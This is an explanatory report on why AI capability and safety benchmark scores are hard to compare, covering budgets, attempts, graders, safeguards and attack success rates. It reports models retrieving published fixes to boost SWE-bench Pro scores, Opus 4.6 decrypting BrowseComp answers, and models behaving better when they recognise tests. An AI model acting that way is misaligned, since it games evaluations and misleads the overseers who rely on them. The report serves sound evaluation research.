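Much of the difference between Vivaria and Inspect could be chance. Success rates were higher under Vivaria on 51 tasks and higher under Inspect on 31, but the difference was statistically significant for only three tasks. The two models that did significantly better under Vivaria, GPT-4o and o3, are both from OpenAI, and the other three are from Anthropic. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but using the same scaffold for every model doesn't guarantee that it suits them all equally well.

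Tools can matter more than the rest of the scaffold. The company Cursor tested models on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems. It then retested them after restricting internet access and blocking access to the project histories, where a model could find the original programmers' fixes. The score of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 dropped from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own coding model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor's audit found that 63% of Opus 4.8's successful solutions had come from retrieving the fix.

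Looking up a published fix can raise a model's score without drawing out more of its programming ability. This works only for problems that somebody has already solved, so the score is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new bug. A best-effort test should give the model every tool that would help with the real job, but no access to the answers.

### Token budgets

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and evaluators usually limit how many a model may use on each task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of raising that limit. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic ten times per task, all in the same scaffold. The table shows how much the average score rose between the usual limit and a larger one.

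| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software problems | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
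| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets are already large. HealthBench scores barely changed even with a budget about 600 times as large. The FrontierMath figure is rough, since it comes from only 12 problems.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates models' 80% time horizons on hacking tasks. Its *More compute, more capability* (2026) found that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

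Token limits change scores partly because longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a person one minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's. No model could finish one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a failure at 2.5 million would show only that the model ran out of tokens.

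The budget also changes the apparent rate of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend line was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. Both trend lines compare models fairly, since each gives every model the same budget, but they measure progress at different budgets.

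AISI still uses the 2.5-million limit for its regular series. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that this keeps results comparable, and that without the limit, success rates would be too high to calculate time horizons. The low budget is therefore partly a way to make the test harder. That is reasonable for a trend line, but the resulting two-hour horizon doesn't mean that models fail at longer tasks in practice. The limit is also becoming less effective, as AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on even the longest tasks in the set.

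McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing every model over the same wide range of budgets and publishing the whole curve. AISI came close to this when it tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, which is a fair measure of progress at that budget. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, so tests at the smaller budget understated what models could do.

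AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports that a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. An attacker could easily pay that, so a low budget is hard to defend in a safety test. But an evaluator who runs 100 tasks ten times each would pay about $10,000 per model. AISI also found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, so further gains become increasingly expensive.

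The security company Irregular suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is very small, because almost nothing succeeds, and when it is very large, because much of the money goes on runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for estimating what an attack would cost, but it may be too low to find the hardest task a model can do.

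Equal token budgets can also cost different amounts. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, down from $50 for Fable 5.1, so the same spending buys 25% more output tokens from the newer model.

### Several attempts at each task

If a model succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in k tries is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

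If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent try, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so its chance of succeeding at least once is about 97%. Evaluators call the average success rate on a single try pass@1, and the share of tasks solved at least once in ten tries pass@10.

It would be a mistake to conclude that a model that scores 30% on a benchmark will score 97% if it gets ten tries. The formula works for a single task, where fresh runs are like repeated tosses of the same coin. A benchmark is more like a bag of different coins. Here are three benchmarks on which a model scores 30% with one try:

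| Chance of success on each task | One try | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 30% on every task | 30% | 97% |
| 60% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 30% | 50% |
| 100% on three tenths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 30% | 30% |

On the second benchmark, the tries aren't independent if we don't know which kind of task the model has. After one failure, the model is more likely to be facing an impossible task, so its chance of success on the second try is only 17%. Tasks in real benchmarks always vary in difficulty, and some have faults that make every attempt fail, so the formula overestimates how much extra tries will help.

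McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the same number of tokens across several runs can change a score substantially. On SWE-bench Pro, one long run per task solved 67.3% of tasks, while ten shorter runs with the same total number of tokens solved 70.1% between them. Each shorter run was weaker than the long one, but even an independent 30% chance per run on every task would have brought the total to about 97%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same change raised the score from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

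Several answers within one run are even less independent, because the model can see what it has already tried. On SWE-bench Pro, FrontierMath and HealthBench, at least 92% of unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. Feedback can help it try a different one. On Humanity's Last Exam, giving several answers raised the score by 9.3 points without feedback, and by 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right.

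Whether to count several attempts depends on whether the user could recognise a success. A hacker can see that an attack has worked, so one success in ten attempts may be enough, but a patient who gets ten different diagnoses usually can't tell which is right. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, even when the model got no feedback. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks.

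Stein-Perlman recounts that Anthropic once planned to give models ten attempts in its safety tests. It expected that a model that passes a task 10% of the time could easily be improved to pass far more often. Such a model has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, if the tries are independent. When Google DeepMind recalculated one AI research score to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to 0.72.

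The number of attempts can differ even within one document. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 reports that the model had 30 attempts at each challenge in the main hacking tests and solved 16 of 18 cryptography challenges. With 30 attempts, a model that solves a challenge only one time in twenty has a 79% chance of solving it at least once, which is enough for it to count as solved. For Cybench, a public set of similar challenges, the same card reports the average success rate for single attempts, which was 60% for Sonnet 4.5, 79% for Opus 4.5 and 93% for Opus 4.6. If those rates held for every challenge, all three models would score almost 100% with 30 attempts, and the differences between them would disappear.

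### Effort and early stopping

Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls roughly how much they think before they answer. It is separate from the token budget, which is a limit that a model may stop well short of. The highest effort setting doesn't always give the best score. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, at "high" effort rather than "max".

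Models run at the same setting also differ in how long they keep working. When Anthropic re-ran a task on fixed hardware that involved speeding up code for training a small language model, Opus 4.8 averaged a 32.64× speedup, 36% below the 50.67× of its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of follow-up improvements, judging the result good enough. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, so Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 had the capability but used it less consistently.

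Under the fixed protocol, Opus 4.8 does worse than Opus 4.7 on this task, and a user who accepts its first result will get slower code. Its performance at full effort is probably close to Opus 4.7's. An evaluator could check this by telling both models to keep improving the code until their time runs out. If the gap closed, most of it would have been due to effort; otherwise, Opus 4.8 would be less capable at this kind of work. McFadyen and colleagues did something similar in their experiments, inviting the model after each answer to refine it or try something else.

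The distinction is less clear for models that are supposed to work on their own. An engineer's skill includes judging whether a result is good enough, and a model that has to be told to keep working is less useful as an independent agent. A test of independent work should therefore count early stopping as a weakness. Evaluators should try to prevent it when they want to measure what a determined user could achieve with the model.

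### Hardware

When an agent writes and runs programs, its score also depends on the computer it uses. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that changed only the limits on memory and processing power. The same Claude model scored 6 percentage points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with no limits than with the strictest ones.

With strict resource limits, 5.8% of runs failed because of infrastructure errors, often because a program briefly used too much memory. Tripling the limits cut these errors to 2.1% but did not clearly change the score, since most of the affected runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limits altogether then raised the score by almost 4 points, because the model could use methods that need a lot of memory.

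A strict memory limit can favour one model over another. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of standard software and exceed the limit before they have written any code. Others write the necessary mathematics from scratch and succeed. Both approaches work when the limit is generous.

Extra memory had a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times as much raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. It has also noticed that success rates change with the time of day, probably because of network traffic, but it hasn't measured this.

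Even identical setups give different results from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They found that a score based on one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they used.

### Scores with and without safeguards

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners and Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers that screen requests about subjects like hacking and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers any request that a classifier flags. Developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal for a flagged request, unless they choose to pass it on to Opus 4.8.

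An evaluator therefore has to decide how to score flagged questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Counting refusals as failures moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. If both scores come from the same set of answers, Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the higher score. On Vals AI's overall index, where few questions triggered the classifiers, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

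A third option is to leave out the flagged questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without Opus 4.8 taking over, close to GPT-5.5's 23.8%. When the evaluators included the tasks Opus 4.8 had taken over, Fable 5 scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%. Leaving tasks out changes the test, so the comparison is fair only if every model is scored on the same remaining tasks.

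The score with Opus 4.8 as a substitute measures what people get in Anthropic's apps, while the score that counts refusals as failures measures what a developer gets without a substitute. An evaluator needs to test Mythos 5 to learn what the model could do if somebody bypassed the safeguards. None of the Fable 5 scores belongs on a trend line that began with models that had fewer safeguards.

Safeguards can also change after a test. Anthropic later adjusted Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms, which would probably raise its score on biology questions even if the model stayed the same.

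Comparisons of newer models have the same problem. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) includes a table in which most Claude results come from models with safeguards on, but some of the hacking results come from the Mythos versions or from Opus 5.5 without safeguards. According to a note, each company's score on one of those hacking tests is based on different tasks, so Mythos 5.2's 76.3% and the 61% scored by OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber don't show which model is better. The safeguards made little difference on a test of scientific work, where Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

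### The rise on the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and web apps. An agent completes a project if its work is at least as good as a paid professional's. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

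The two results probably cover the same projects. All four scores for the index in Anthropic's table match a whole number of successes out of 240. Four unrelated percentages would all do so only about once in 300 times.

The scaffold almost certainly changed, because Manus comes with its own. The index's creators had already changed their scaffolds by July 2026, when the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported results for newer models with stronger ones. Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects and Opus 4.8 completed 8.3%, compared with 4.17% for the previous leader, Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Cowork product.

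The graders may have changed too. The Decoder reports that human evaluators at the Center for AI Safety judge the work for the official index. Anthropic states in its table that Fable 5.2 ran at high effort with its safeguards on, but doesn't name the scaffold or the graders there. It refers readers to the system card for its methods.

If the grading standard stayed the same, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is good evidence that the best available agents can do far more freelance work than a year earlier. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from better models and how much from better scaffolds. The best comparison in Anthropic's table for separating the two is between Fable 5.1 at 17.9% and Fable 5.2 at 41.3%, provided that both used the same scaffold. GPT-6 Astra's 20.8% is harder to interpret because that model may have run under a different protocol. Anthropic's system card for Mythos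 5 says that figures for other companies' models generally come from those companies or from public leaderboards, and the same may be true here.

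## Comparing refusal rates and attack success rates

Safety scores depend on prompts, tools and the number of attempts as much as capability scores do, and they can also change for other reasons. The two most common safety scores are the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and the attack success rate, which is how often attempts to make a model break its rules succeed.

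Whether a response counts as safe depends on a policy that people write and may revise, whereas the right answer to a maths problem stays the same. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, calls such tests normative because they judge a model's potential to cause harm. A model can also become less safe by becoming more capable. GPT-2, for example, could not have helped anyone design a weapon, even if it had complied with every request.

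Suppose an evaluator keeps 1,000 responses from one model, and 30 of them break the developer's policy. The developer then revises the policy. Ten of the 30 become acceptable, but 40 responses that used to be acceptable now break the rules. The violation rate doubles from 3% to 6%, although the responses are the same. The evaluator can at least hold old and new models to the same standard by applying the new policy to both. But the developer trained the old model to follow the old policy, so this comparison counts some responses as failures even though they complied with the policy the model was trained to follow.

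Attacks also change over time, so equal attack success rates published in different years don't show that two models are equally safe. Suppose last year's attacks succeed against last year's model 20% of the time, and this year's attacks succeed against this year's model 20% of the time. The new model would still be safer against both sets of attacks if the old attacks succeeded against it only 5% of the time and the new attacks succeeded against the old model 50% of the time.

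Keeping the attacks fixed has the opposite drawback, because developers train their models to resist known attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. OpenAI took the test items from the same data it used for training, and warns that the results don't show how well the model would resist new attacks.

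### Tests built from past failures

For GPT-5, OpenAI reported that recent models scored close to 100% on its "Standard" test of disallowed content, so the test could no longer measure small changes in safety. OpenAI planned to stop publishing these scores and to use the Production Benchmarks, a harder set of conversations that resemble difficult cases from real use. According to the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI built this set around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well.

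Evaluators have good reason to choose hard cases, because violations can be rare in ordinary conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took a representative sample of recent conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the last reply in each one again, and classified the new replies automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy. At that rate of about one violation in 2,100 outputs, an evaluator would need about 21,000 ordinary outputs to find ten violations.

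But a test made from one model's failures is unfair to that model. Take two equally safe models, A and B, and 10,000 conversations:

| Conversations | Number | A's failure rate | B's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for A | 200 | 50% | 10% |
| Hard for B | 200 | 10% | 50% |
| All others | 9,600 | 0% | 0% |

Each model should fail 120 times, or 1.2% of the time. The evaluator runs A once and turns its 120 failures into a test. About 100 of them come from the conversations that are hard for A and 20 from those that are hard for B. When both models take this test, A should fail 100 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.1 = 52 items and B should fail 100 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.5 = 20, so A passes 57% of the items and B passes 83%.

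If B is A's successor, the developer will report a 26-point gain in safety when there was none. Even A appears to improve. It failed every item when the evaluator collected them, but now passes more than half because some of its original failures were due to chance. A test built equally from both models' failures would give them the same score.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from real use and from red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave. If many of those requests were included because GPT-5.6 Sol or similar models had failed on them, the new model would have scored higher even if it were no safer. The size of this effect depends on which models' failures were used to select the requests and how closely those models' weaknesses match those of the models being tested.

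The bias usually favours a new model, since its own failures can't have supplied items that are older than it is. A fall in score is therefore more informative than a rise of the same size. The GPT-5.5 Instant card includes several falls. These are some of the scores for four versions of GPT Instant, as the percentage of responses that did not break OpenAI's policy:

| Category | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
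|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 90.7 | 94.7 | 92.7 | 95.7 |
| Hate | 92.3 | 85.2 | 90.4 | 82.7 |
| Gore | 84.4 | 76.6 | 86.7 | 70.3 |
| Sexual content | 93.2 | 94.0 | 85.7 | 80.6 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 92.4 | 90.8 | 84.5 | 81.0 |

OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant using a paired McNemar test, which considers only the conversations where one model passed and the other failed. Only the score drops for gore and sexual content were statistically significant. When a category has few items, even a fairly large drop can fail to be significant. If a category has 100 conversations, and a new model fails 10 that the old one passed and passes 3 that the old one failed, its score drops by 7 points but the p-value is about 0.09.

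Testing each model only against the one before it can also miss a slow decline. In the category for sexual content involving minors, the score fell with every release, by 11.4 points in total, but the card reports a test of only the last drop. The scores are for the models without OpenAI's additional safeguards, so users would see fewer violations than they suggest.

The labels in such tables can also change between cards. OpenAI had recently merged "harassment" into "hate", so the "hate" score in an earlier card covers a different set of items. It had also renamed "violence" as "gore" without changing the test.

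OpenAI gives older models' scores for their latest versions, and warns that these may differ slightly from the scores it published at launch. It repeats the warning for GPT-5.6. Using the latest versions makes the scores in one table comparable, as long as the test and grader are the same. But the table then shows how safe GPT-5.3 Instant is after any updates, which may differ from how safe it was at launch.

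Safety tests can also be run differently from capability tests. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting it offers users, because most use is at that setting, and capability tests at the highest. A model's high safety score and high capability score may therefore come from different settings.

### The parts of an attack success rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when two attack success rates can be compared. Their answer depends on what went into each rate:

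- the goals, which are the harmful requests that the attacker wants the model to fulfil
- the attack, including what the attacker knows and can spend
- the number of attempts at each goal
- the grader that decides whether a response counts as a success
- the aggregation rule, which turns the grader's verdicts into one result for each goal

Despite its name, the rate is usually a share of goals instead of a share of attacks. With the most common aggregation rule, it is:

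attack success rate = (goals with at least one response graded as a success) / (all goals)

Changing any of the five parts changes the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for another. No sample size would make that comparison fair. For them, two rates are comparable only if the underlying quantities are worth comparing and each rate validly measures its own quantity.

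Attack success rates can also mislead when the test includes requests that don't clearly violate the developer's policy. One study used 160 supposedly harmful requests, ten for each type of forbidden content, and reported success rates above 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues later read the ten political requests and judged that answering them would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answered all ten would look very unsafe on this part of the test while behaving mostly as its developer intended.

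### How attempts change the ranking

One published comparison of two attacks on the same model, Llama 2 13B-Chat, gave success rates of 89% and 31%. The first rate was based on the best of 392 responses for each goal, and the second on a single response. If each response independently had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. The gap therefore doesn't show that the first attack is better.

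Repeated attempts may explain much of the success of elaborate attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat the 160 requests from the earlier study with no attack, and sampled 50 responses to each. In one sampling setting, 83% of the requests got at least one response that counted as a success. The best attack in the earlier study had scored 88% against this model with a similar number of attempts, although that study used a different grader.

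The number of attempts can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose there are 100 goals. Model A always complies with two of them and never with the rest, while model B has a 1% chance of complying with each goal on each attempt. With one attempt per goal, A's attack success rate is 2% and B's is 1%. With 90 attempts, A's is still 2% but B's is about 60%. B is safer if most people ask only once, but A is safer against someone who keeps trying.

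The way a test counts violations in long conversations raises a similar problem. OpenAI's standard tests grade only the final response. Its newer tests of mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm simulate whole conversations and report the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 91.3% on the simulated self-harm conversations. If every conversation had ten messages from the model, the share of conversations with no violation could be anywhere from 13%, if no conversation had more than one violation, to 91%, if all the violations were in a few conversations where every model message violated policy. For a vulnerable user, the share of conversations without a violation probably matters more than the share of messages that comply.

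### How graders change the result

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests and three graders. The first grader counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on people's preferences between responses. The third was a language model, Qwen3-30B, instructed to check whether the response refused and how specific and convincing it was. Averaged over all attacks and models, the success rate was 68.3% with the first grader, 20.0% with the second and 26.8% with the third.

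The choice of grader also changed which model looked safest. These are the results for one of the eight attacks:

| Grader | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 88% | 96% | 90% |
| Trained classifier | 60% | 44% | 34% |
| Language model with instructions | 8% | 34% | 20% |

Llama 2 was the most vulnerable of the three models according to the classifier, and the least vulnerable according to the language model.

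The graders disagreed most about another attack, which succeeded 96.0% of the time with the first grader and 2.7% with the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 responses that one model gave and found that 31 merely restated the request. Such a response contains no refusal phrase, but it doesn't help the attacker. No grader was always the strictest. A third attack never succeeded according to the classifier but succeeded 37.3% of the time according to the language model. Nguyen and colleagues had no human verdicts to compare with, so their results show how much the graders disagree but not which is most accurate.

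A grader can distort a comparison even if it is equally accurate for both models. Let α be the true attack success rate, t the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. For one attempt per goal, the expected measured rate is:

measured rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time about each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The grader labels as harmful 76% of the first model's harmful responses and 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second model. The second model's measured rate is higher because most of the grader's mistakes about it are false alarms. They also cite a study in which two real graders often mistook a particular kind of safe response from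 Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

False alarms also hide progress. With t at 90% and f at 5%, a fall in the true rate from 10% to 1% lowers the measured rate only from 13.5% to about 5.9%. The model has become ten times as safe by this measure, but appears to be little more than twice as safe. An evaluator who has people check a sample of verdicts for each model can estimate t and f, and then solve the equation for the true rate:

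α = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

Grader errors matter more when a test allows repeated attempts. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, a perfectly safe model that gives 100 responses per goal will appear to fail on 63% of the goals. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem in its test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. When the simulated attacker has a large budget, a good score requires both the model and the grader to be robust in every scenario. GPT-5.5 Instant did worse on this test than GPT-5.3 Instant, but OpenAI calls the result "directional rather than definitive". OpenAI had replaced an easier test with this one just before the launch of GPT-5.4, so jailbreak scores from before the change can't be compared with later ones.

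### A study of two generations of models

A careful comparison over time would use the same prompts for old and new models and have people grade the responses. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) did this for four families of models that accept text and images. Professional red-teamers wrote 726 prompts, half of them with images. Human raters then gave 82,256 ratings of how harmful the responses were, on a five-point scale. Ford and colleagues conclude that, from one generation to the next, attacks succeeded more often against the GPT and Claude models and less often against Pixtral and Qwen.

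Their attack success rates closely match the share of ratings that were at least "mildly harmful", a level that the scale defines as minor, negligible impact. The published counts also allow a stricter threshold:

| Old model and successor | At least mildly harmful | At least moderately harmful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19.2% → 26.6% | 15.2% → 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% → 19.1% | 5.7% → 8.2% |
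| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62.4% → 54.9% | 53.4% → 43.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 38.6% → 33.9% | 30.9% → 26.9% |

With the stricter threshold, GPT-5 is safer than GPT-4o. The share of ratings in the two most serious categories fell even more, from 9.4% to 5.5%. Claude's rise shrinks from 8.5 points to 2.5 with the stricter threshold.

The raters also changed: seventeen people rated the first generation and twelve rated the second. The statistical analysis lists 29 participants, so apparently nobody rated both. Ford and colleagues adjusted for how harsh each rater was, but with no raters in common, they could not tell whether the second panel was harsher or the models were more harmful. A panel that was harsher about everything would have raised all four families' rates, and two fell. But a panel that was quicker to call a borderline answer "mildly harmful" could have raised the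 rates for GPT and Claude in particular, because most of their answers were harmless or nearly so, and raters disagreed most often about whether an answer was harmless or mildly harmful.

Refusals changed more than anything else. In 62.8% of ratings of GPT-4o, raters classed the response as a standard refusal, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. For Claude, the share fell from 12.9% to under 2%. Hardly anyone would call a one-line refusal mildly harmful, but people may well disagree about a longer answer that engages with the request and avoids the dangerous part. The newer models produced many more answers of this kind.

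The paper also gives conflicting results for the first generation. GPT-4o's attack success rate on text prompts is 4.3% in the main text but 30% in an appendix table. GPT-5's rate is 26% in both places, so it is much worse than GPT-4o according to the main text but slightly better according to the appendix. The 30% rate fits the counts of ratings.

The claim that GPT models became less safe is therefore unsupported, because it depends on counting negligible harm as a successful attack. There is better evidence for a small rise in harmful answers from Claude, but the change of raters could explain it. An inexpensive check would be to have one group rate a mixed sample of saved responses from both generations without knowing which model wrote each one.

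Most safety benchmarks could not support this kind of check. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed rely on the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

### Whether safety tests measure one trait

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* shows that eight widely used safety tests do not all measure a single trait, so an evaluator cannot assume that one test can replace another or that their scores can be linked. A single underlying trait explained only 47% of the variation in the models' estimated abilities on the eight tests. Three traits, which the researchers call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

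Five of the eight tests are labelled as measuring refusal of harmful requests, but they fall into three groups. Three of them, including HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, mainly measure refusal strictness. Do-Not-Answer groups with a test of truthfulness, and AdvBench groups with a test of answers to health questions. AdvBench and the health test may group together partly because they are the only two of the eight graded by searching responses for particular strings of text. The number of traits is also uncertain, since some statistical criteria favour two instead of three, although all of them reject a one-trait model.

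Models that score well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tend to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which checks whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). This makes an average of safety scores misleading. With five tests of refusal and one of unnecessary refusal, a model that refuses everything averages 83%, which is higher than a model that scores 80% on all six. A developer could raise such an average every year by making its models refuse more. OpenAI's claim about GPT-6 Astra is stronger in this respect because the company reports that the model both handles unsafe requests better and refuses fewer harmless ones.

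*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* covers many more tests but fewer models. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators claimed to measure. They checked whether tests of the same thing ranked models similarly (convergent validity) and whether tests of different things agreed less (discriminant validity). Tests of reasoning or knowledge ranked models consistently. For tests of refusal, bias or the ability to recognise unsafe content, correlations between tests with the same label were often close to zero or negative.

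Two benchmarks tended to rank models more similarly if they shared a format, such as multiple choice or free answers with an AI grader. This effect was about twice as strong as the effect of sharing a label, such as refusal. When the researchers classified formats only by whether they used an AI grader, the label no longer predicted any similarity. For example, a multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other tests of refusal.

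Tests in the same group may correlate weakly even if each is a good measure of its own part of the subject. The researchers chose the groups themselves, and a broad label such as "bias" may cover several problems that need not occur together. A model could treat men and women equally and still favour some nationalities. A fall in one kind of bias would then be little evidence of a fall in the others, just as the lower averages on translated bias tests didn't show that the models were fairer.

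Some safety tests appear to measure something other than safety. The accuracy score from BBQ, often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, correlates more strongly with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. One BBQ question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, so the next release could score better only because it reasons better.

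## Safety tests that models can recognise as tests

A safety score can improve because a model has become better at recognising tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If two models are equally likely to misbehave in real use, but one recognises tests more often and behaves better when it does, that model will get the better safety score. The test therefore lacks measurement invariance. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator once declined to issue an alignment assessment (a judgment of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

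A simple formula shows the size of the effect:

observed rate = r × m(test) + (1 − r) × m(use)

Here r is the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, and m(test) is how often it misbehaves in those runs. The formula holds if the model misbehaves in the other runs as often as it does in real use, m(use).

An old and a new model from the same developer could both misbehave 10% of the time in real use and in tests they don't recognise, but only 1% of the time in tests they do recognise. If the old model recognises 20% of tests, its observed rate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%. If the new one recognises 80%, its observed rate is 2.8%. The observed rate falls by about two thirds, although the rate in real use is still 10%.

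Rearranging the formula separates the two things that cause the error:

observed rate = m(use) − r × [m(use) − m(test)]

The test understates the misbehaviour rate by the recognition rate times the gap between the misbehaviour rates with and without recognition. For the new model, that is 0.8 × 9, or 7.2 percentage points. If the gap is zero, recognition does not bias the result, however common it is.

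An evaluator who knew r and m(test) could solve for m(use), but when r is high, small errors in either input can change the answer a lot. With an observed rate of 2.8% and m(test) at 1%, m(use) is 7% if r is 0.7, 10% if r is 0.8 and 19% if r is 0.9.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and decrypted the test's answers. This could have raised its capability score.

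### How researchers measure recognition

Researchers can ask a model whether it is facing a test, read its reasoning for signs of suspicion, or look for signs in its internal activity. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, the three methods give very different numbers:

| Method | Result for Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| Ask the model to tell real transcripts from synthetic copies, in pairs | 95% correct |
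| Count the runs in which it mentions a possible test unprompted | 9.8% in one test, 2.8% in another |
| Look inside the model for suspicion that shaped a choice | 32% of transcripts |

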